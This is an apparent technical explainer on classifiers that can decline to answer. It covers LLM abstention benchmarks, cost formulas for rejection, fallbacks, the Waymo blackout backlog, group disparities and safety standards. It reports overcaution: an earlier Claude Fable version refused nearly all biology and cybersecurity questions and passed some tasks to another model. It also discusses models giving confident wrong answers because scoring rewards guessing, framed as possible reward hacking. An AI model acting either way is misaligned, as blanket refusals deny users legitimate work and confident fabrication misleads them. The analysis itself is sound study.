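The check lowers accuracy for all four models, but it is worth using for each of them if a rejection is less than about two thirds as bad as an error. It takes three calls to the model instead of one, and it misses any error that the model repeats. Even with the check, 13% of Gemini's answers were wrong.

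Stating the penalty in the prompt made the models abstain more, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so refusing every question would have scored higher. A designer can't rely on a model to abstain often enough just because the prompt states the penalty for an error.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the original analysis names two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for answering, but does not separate them experimentally. The paper tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with unanswerable questions. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but they call for different honest responses.

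AbstentionBench tested one family of models, Tülu 3, after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, as expected from the scoring argument. But on questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply in an earlier stage, when the models learned to imitate example responses. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the examples contained too few questions of that kind. Scoring is therefore probably one cause among several. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so a model that abstains well when told the penalty may not do so otherwise.

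### The models of late 2026

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. It got 79% right and 12% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. In an April 2026 snapshot of *AA-Omniscience*, the best net score was 33 and the best accuracy was 57%. The question set has changed since then, but the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is real.

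Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model but not the most cautious. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining more than half the time (12 of 21). For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon this figure is 4%, so at most 4% of all its answers are wrong. But Carbon's net score is below the top three, which implies that it gets no more than about 65% of questions right and declines at least a third. On these numbers, Carbon is the better choice only if a rejection is less than about 0.44 times as bad as an error, and the true limit may be lower. The questions test open recall, so a designer would have to repeat the comparison on a fixed list of labels.

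### Main classifier, checker or fallback?

A pretrained model is most attractive as the main classifier when there are few labeled examples for training or when the style of the inputs will vary. The designer still needs labeled examples to set a threshold for declining to answer, preferably on token probabilities or raw scores. These examples should be new and never have been on the web, because the model may do better on data it has already seen. The designer has to set the threshold again if the supplier changes the model.

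Some suppliers also train or configure their models to refuse questions for reasons other than uncertainty. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article on an earlier version of Fable, reports that the model passed about 8% of one benchmark's tasks to another model, and that a second tester saw it refuse nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Refusing cybersecurity questions would be a serious drawback in a network monitor.

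A pretrained model used as a checker has to run on every input whose answer needs checking, which can take far more compute than the small classifier it checks. The checker is most useful if its errors differ from the main classifier's. Language models often choose the same wrong answer, so a second one may be a poor checker for the first. If the checker is clearly more accurate than the main classifier, the objection to SPROUT applies, and the designer should compare the pair with the checker alone.

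As a fallback, the model runs only on rejected inputs, which saves compute, but these are the hardest inputs. Suppose it answers all 1,200 rejections in the four-way count and gets 70% of them right. Right answers rise from 86% to 94.4% of all inputs, but the residual error rises from 2% to 5.6%. That is worthwhile only if a rejection is more than 0.3 times as bad as an error. Giving the fallback its own rejection threshold would prevent some of the 360 new errors. The designer should set that threshold using rejected inputs, because the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs will overstate its accuracy on rejected ones.

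## What should happen after a rejection, and when is the result safe enough?

When the classifier rejects an input, the surrounding system can fall back on a pretrained model, brake, ask a person, or carry on with less information. The safe choice depends on how much time is left and whether the system can safely do nothing.

### Responses on the road, on rails, in flight and in medicine

A car can often safely reject a road sign. Khokhar and colleagues suggest that it could then check GPS data or alert the driver, provided that recognition comes early enough for braking or steering to work. A rejection by a pedestrian detector leaves less room for delay, so they expect it to trigger emergency braking.

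At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 meters per second and needs about 19 meters to stop if it slows by 5 meters per second every second. If its camera picks up a stop sign 60 meters away, the classifier has almost three seconds before the car must brake. At ten pictures per second, that is 29 attempts, so a single rejection does no harm. But the pictures are very similar, and whatever caused the first rejection, such as dirt on the sign, will probably cause the next. Asking the driver wouldn't help here, because in the five seconds a driver might need to take over, the car would travel 69 meters and pass the sign.

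The parts of a traditional railway control system exchange messages in fixed cycles. If a part sends nothing for many cycles in a row, the system treats it as broken and moves to a safe state. Khokhar and colleagues think that rejecting classifiers suit this scheme extremely well, because repeated rejections would have the same effect as sending no messages. The scheme also tolerates an isolated rejection, as the car does.

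An aircraft can't stop, so its response to a rejection has to keep it flying, for example by switching to another sensor or a simpler controller. The backup may perform worse than the classifier, but it has to be dependable because there may be no other backup.

In medicine, the usual response is to refer the patient to a specialist. A referral takes days or weeks instead of seconds, and often means travel, lost work and worry for the patient.

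### The break-even rule

Whether the checks are worth having depends on how these costs compare with the cost of an error. Let an error cost E and a rejection R, both compared with a correct answer. By the rule from the four-way count, the checks then pay when

E / R > 1 / (φm ratio)

The random forest's input check on the CICIDS18 network data had a φm ratio of 0.44. The check is therefore worth using if an error is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a rejection. A missed attack is surely that much worse than a second look at some network traffic, but a false alarm may not be.

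This rule compares the checks with no checks at all, so it can approve a threshold that is much too strict. The cost function of Condessa and colleagues can compare any two settings of the same classifier. Suppose an error costs 5 and a rejection 1, and a stricter threshold in the four-way count would reject 1,000 more inputs but catch only 100 more errors:

| Checks | Errors delivered | Rejections | Total cost |
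|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| As in the four-way count | 200 | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| Stricter threshold | 100 | 2,200 | 2,700 |

The stricter threshold still has a φm ratio of 0.41 and is much better than having no checks. But only a tenth of the additional rejections are warranted, so it is worthwhile only if an error is more than ten times as harmful as a rejection.

R also has to include the fallback's own mistakes. Suppose each referral costs d in time and effort, and the fallback gets a share q of the referred cases wrong, at the same cost E as any other error. Then R = d + qE, and the checks pay when

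E × (φm ratio − q) > d

With a φm ratio of 0.44 and a fallback that is wrong on 20% of referred cases, the checks are worthwhile only if an error is more than 4.2 times as bad as a referral. If the fallback is wrong on 44% or more of those cases, the checks are never worthwhile, because the fallback makes at least as many errors as the checks prevent.

### Choosing a classifier by its value

The consequences of errors and rejections also affect which classifier to use. *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) assigns a value of 1 to a correct answer, 0 to a rejection and −k to an error. In the symbols of the four-way count, the average value per input is αw − k·εw. If this is negative, rejecting every input would be better.

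Their k measures how far an error falls below a rejection, while E and R are measured from a correct answer. An error is k + 1 below a correct answer and a rejection is 1 below it, so E / R = k + 1, and the break-even ratio of 2.3 corresponds to a k of 1.3. For the classifier in the four-way count, the value without checks is 0.90 − 0.10k, which is negative when k exceeds 9. With the checks, the value is 0.86 − 0.02k, which stays positive until k reaches 43.

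If the probabilities are accurate, the best policy is to answer only when the top probability exceeds k / (k + 1), which is Chow's rule with c = 1 / (k + 1). Sayin and colleagues applied this threshold to classifiers of hate speech, clickbait and product reviews. The table shows their results for classifying Amazon reviews of electronics. The first two models were trained on reviews of other kinds of products, and the last two are fine-tuned language models.

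| Model | Accuracy | Value, k = 1 | Value, k = 4 | Value, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.2% | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Multi-task tri-training | 80.8% | 0.62 | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| SieBERT | 84.2% | 0.69 | 0.22 | −0.71 |
| GPT-3 | 82.0% | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

SieBERT is the most accurate and has the highest value when k is 1. When k is 10, it has the lowest value, and using it would be far worse than rejecting every review. The threshold is then 91%, and SieBERT gives too many wrong answers with confidence above that. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, still has a slightly positive value when k is 10.

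These models are old, but the same reversal could happen with newer ones, because a fixed probability threshold lowers the value of an overconfident model even if it ranks its answers well. At k = 10, temperature scaling raised the value of multi-task tri-training from −0.58 to 0, the same as rejecting everything, and raised that of logistic regression to 0.10. Sayin and colleagues add that choosing the threshold on validation data seems to work better than recalibrating. That makes sense, because a designer who measures value directly can always fall back on rejecting everything.

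The same concern applies to the cyber-physical systems that the Florence group studies. *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers on tabular data for failure prediction, intrusion detection and error detection. The classifier chosen by counting costs often differed from the one chosen by standard measures.

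Finding k is the difficult part. According to the 2025 paper that introduced the value measure, product managers at ServiceNow, a business software company where one of the researchers works, never gave right and wrong answers equal weight. They also rarely considered a missing answer as bad as a misleading one. These judgments support rejection in general, but they are consistent with a wide range of k. A designer can at least calculate the measure for several plausible values of k and see whether the choice of classifier changes.

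### When the response does harm

These formulas assign the same penalty to every rejection, regardless of who bears the burden or what the system does next. Two deployments show how inaccurate that can be.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed a Google system in 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses photographed the retinas of patients with diabetes, and the system checked the photographs for signs of an eye disease that can cause blindness. Like an input check, it rejected photographs that were too poor to grade. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs.

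Much of this was due to conditions in the clinics. Only two had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken, and poor lighting produced poor photographs. The rule was to refer any patient with an ungradable image to a specialist, which could mean a trip to a distant hospital for someone with healthy eyes. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because of this. The team later kept the same image check but had specialists review the rejected images before deciding on a referral, so a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral.

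The other case involved a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 meters) underneath it. Cruise said in its recall notice that the software had wrongly identified the crash as a side impact and therefore tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying put.

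As far as the public account shows, no classifier rejected anything in that sequence. But pulling over is a standard safe response for a driverless car, and here it caused serious harm. The car chose between staying put and pulling over based on another classification, which was wrong. If a fail-controlled classifier hands over to such a response after a rejection, its safety depends on the system choosing the right response.

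### When every car asks at once

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis had to cross intersections with dark traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat such an intersection as a four-way stop but occasionally send a remote worker a request to confirm the decision. The request works much like a rejection, although Waymo hasn't said that a classifier's low confidence triggers it.

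The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sent so many confirmation requests in a short time that a backlog built up, and some cars waited where they were, which made the traffic jams worse. Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car needed outside help, according to its filing with California's regulator. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

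The SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports 63 or more retrievals, which fits the filing. It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this probably counts stops instead of cars. A company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., which would average about two stops per car.

Most of the stops resolved themselves, but a few did serious harm. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. The surge also overwhelmed Waymo's hotline for first responders, which the city needed for reporting stalled cars. The city's dispatchers called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* confirms that one call spent 53 minutes on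 hold.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. If each request takes 30 seconds, a figure invented for illustration, they can handle 140 requests per minute. If 800 cars each ask for help once an hour at random times, about 13 requests arrive per minute. If all 800 ask at the same moment, the assistants clear 280 requests in the first two minutes. The other 520 cars wait longer, and the last one waits almost six minutes. Each car's rejection rate over the whole day may be the same in both cases.

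Rejections, like the shared errors discussed earlier, can happen together. A designer who knows only the average rejection rate can't tell how many assistants are needed, because a single event can make every car reject at once. A shift in the data can also cause many rejections at once. In the earlier example, where all scores fell, rejections rose from 1,200 to 7,840 per 10,000 inputs, so a team staffed for 1,200 would face more than six times its normal workload.

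Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free particular cars first. He suspects that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause even longer delays than the shortage of staff would. He wrote before Waymo had explained the backlog, and he also considered that the outage might have cut off communication or that the cars might have rejected the assistants' suggestions.

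Smith, a legal scholar, has argued for years that the industry's definition of a safe stopping state is too weak. Under the standard that defines levels of driving automation, a level 4 car should bring itself to a "minimal risk condition" without a human driver's help. In his view, a car has not done this if it simply pauses in a traffic lane in a way no human driver would, and it should arguably count as level 3, where a person must be ready to take over.

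Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed how Waymo managed its operations rather than a fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's account partly supports him. The company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages, but Waymo had not adjusted them to the size of its fleet.

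Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so a car at a dark traffic light doesn't need to request help, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In effect, the company lowered the threshold for answering in the unusual conditions that caused the rejections. That is sensible if the uncertainty was about whether the light was off or the cameras had missed it, because news of an outage settles the question. If the uncertainty was about whether cross traffic would stop, the news doesn't resolve it, and the lower threshold could replace a rejection with an error.

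### Who gets the errors and the rejections?

An average can also hide large differences between groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested rejection on five data sets of images and text in which a shortcut makes the classifier less accurate for some groups. Rejecting the least confident predictions raised average accuracy but often widened the gap between groups. When the task was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier rejected more predictions.

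They explain this with the margin, which is the confidence of a prediction, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold removes the predictions with margins close to zero. If a group's margins follow a bell curve centered above zero, a stricter threshold raises accuracy because most of the remaining predictions are right, whereas a center below zero means that most are wrong and accuracy falls. The turning point is an accuracy of 50% before any rejection.

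The next table applies this to two invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The check rejects margins between −1 and 1.

| | Accuracy without rejection | Coverage with the check | Accuracy among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 62% | 98% |
| Group B | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The gap grows from 50 to 66 points. The classifier also answers twice as many of group B's inputs wrongly as correctly, and the check sends two thirds of the group to the fallback, where they may have to wait. If group B makes up only 5% of all inputs, overall accuracy among answered inputs still rises from 87.5% to 96%.

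Jones and colleagues found that rejection helped all groups when they first trained the classifier to be similarly accurate on each. The result fits the theory, but this training requires knowing in advance which groups matter. A simpler precaution is to fill in a separate four-way table for each group, which requires group labels only for testing.

What reviewers are told about a rejected input can change how well they judge it. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge wildlife photographs that a classifier had deferred to them, and varied whether they knew about the deferral and whether they saw the classifier's prediction. People did significantly better when they knew about the deferral but did not see the prediction.

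That result makes sense, since a label from a classifier that was probably unsure is as likely to mislead as to help. But the result comes from one task, and in another the rejected label might be useful. The fallback's error rate, q, has to be measured with people using the real system on real rejected cases, because their accuracy on an ordinary sample without the system may be quite different.

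### How many demands show that a system is safe?

Suppose the designer has settled on a response and now wants to show that the system gives a wrong output at most once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is any input that calls for an answer. The bound used earlier to set rejection thresholds works here too. After n independent demands without a wrong output, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is

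1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

Establishing a bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 demands without a wrong output, or about 47,000 in total if one occurs. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 26% chance of failing the 30,000-demand test by making at least one error.

Rejections count as demands here, so the bound applies to the residual error. At 88% coverage, bounding the selective risk at the same level takes about 34,000 demands, because only answered demands count. A system that rejects everything passes the residual-error test, so the tester also needs a limit on rejections. If the response to a rejection can do harm, as in San Francisco, a harmful response has to count as a failure.

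Testing the classifier and the checks separately on inputs typical of use is no quicker than testing them together. Suppose the classifier errs on 10% of inputs and the checks miss at most 1 in 1,000 of those errors, so that the residual error rate is at most 1 in 10,000 inputs. Showing that the checks miss so few errors takes 3,000 errors with none missed, and collecting those errors takes 30,000 inputs. The tester could collect errors faster by looking for hard inputs, but those errors might differ from the ones that occur in use.

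The demands have to be independent and drawn from real use. Suppose 30,000 video frames come from 100 scenes of 300 frames each, and results within a scene have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula used earlier for ensembles, the frames count as only about 200 independent demands, and the bound rises from 0.01% to 1.5%. Changing the classifier or its threshold also resets the count to zero, unless the developer can show that the old results still apply.

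The bound is an average over the conditions in the test, so performance in a rare condition can be much worse. Waymo had more than 100 million miles of driverless experience by the time of the power cut. Those miles were strong evidence about ordinary driving, but they did not show what hundreds of cars would do together in a large blackout.

### What the safety standards require

IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, sets numerical targets for four safety integrity levels (SILs). The target is a probability of failure on demand for a function needed at most once a year, and a rate of dangerous failures per hour for one needed more often or continuously. The table gives the upper limit for each level and the amount of failure-free testing needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a function meets it.

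| Level | Failures per demand, below | Demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The two kinds of target are easy to confuse. One wrong output in 10,000 demands is the limit for SIL 4 only if the function is rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown. A camera classifier that labels ten pictures per second faces 36,000 demands per hour, so the same error rate gives 3.6 wrong labels per hour. To meet even SIL 1, no more than 1 in 360,000 of those wrong labels may lead to a dangerous failure. Whether that is realistic depends on the rest of the system, such as whether the car acts on a single picture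 or waits for several that agree.

A thousand cars driving day and night would need 34 years to collect the 300 million hours for SIL 4, so testing alone is impractical at the higher levels. The standard also sets requirements for how developers specify, build and check the system throughout its life. The quality of that process limits the level a system can reach, even if the system never fails in testing.

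Engineers wrote these rules for conventional hardware and software, where a developer can trace each function to a specification. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the vehicle, specify and check the data, and look for ways the component could fall short. They then support the claim of safety with a structured argument and keep monitoring the component after release. The document doesn't set one acceptable error rate for all classifiers. For a fail-controlled classifier, the argument would have to cover the classifier, the checks, the response and the people who handle rejections. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it.

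Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding but less specific. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and the article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also requires measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data, where appropriate. A rejection option with a sound fallback would help a provider comply. But the article sets no maximum error rate and doesn't specify whether accuracy means the share of correct answers among all inputs or only among those the system answers. A provider could therefore report either 97.7% or 86% for the system in the four-way count, and should report the coverage too.

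As of December 2026, Article 15 doesn't apply to most of the examples here. Cars, trains and aircraft fall under their own EU safety laws, and the Act's requirements have to be adopted through those laws. For AI in medical devices, the Act's original starting date was August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as August 2, 2028. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring and operating power and water supplies, the original date was August 2, 2026, and the proposal would move it to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Providers of systems for these listed uses have to check which of the two dates applies.
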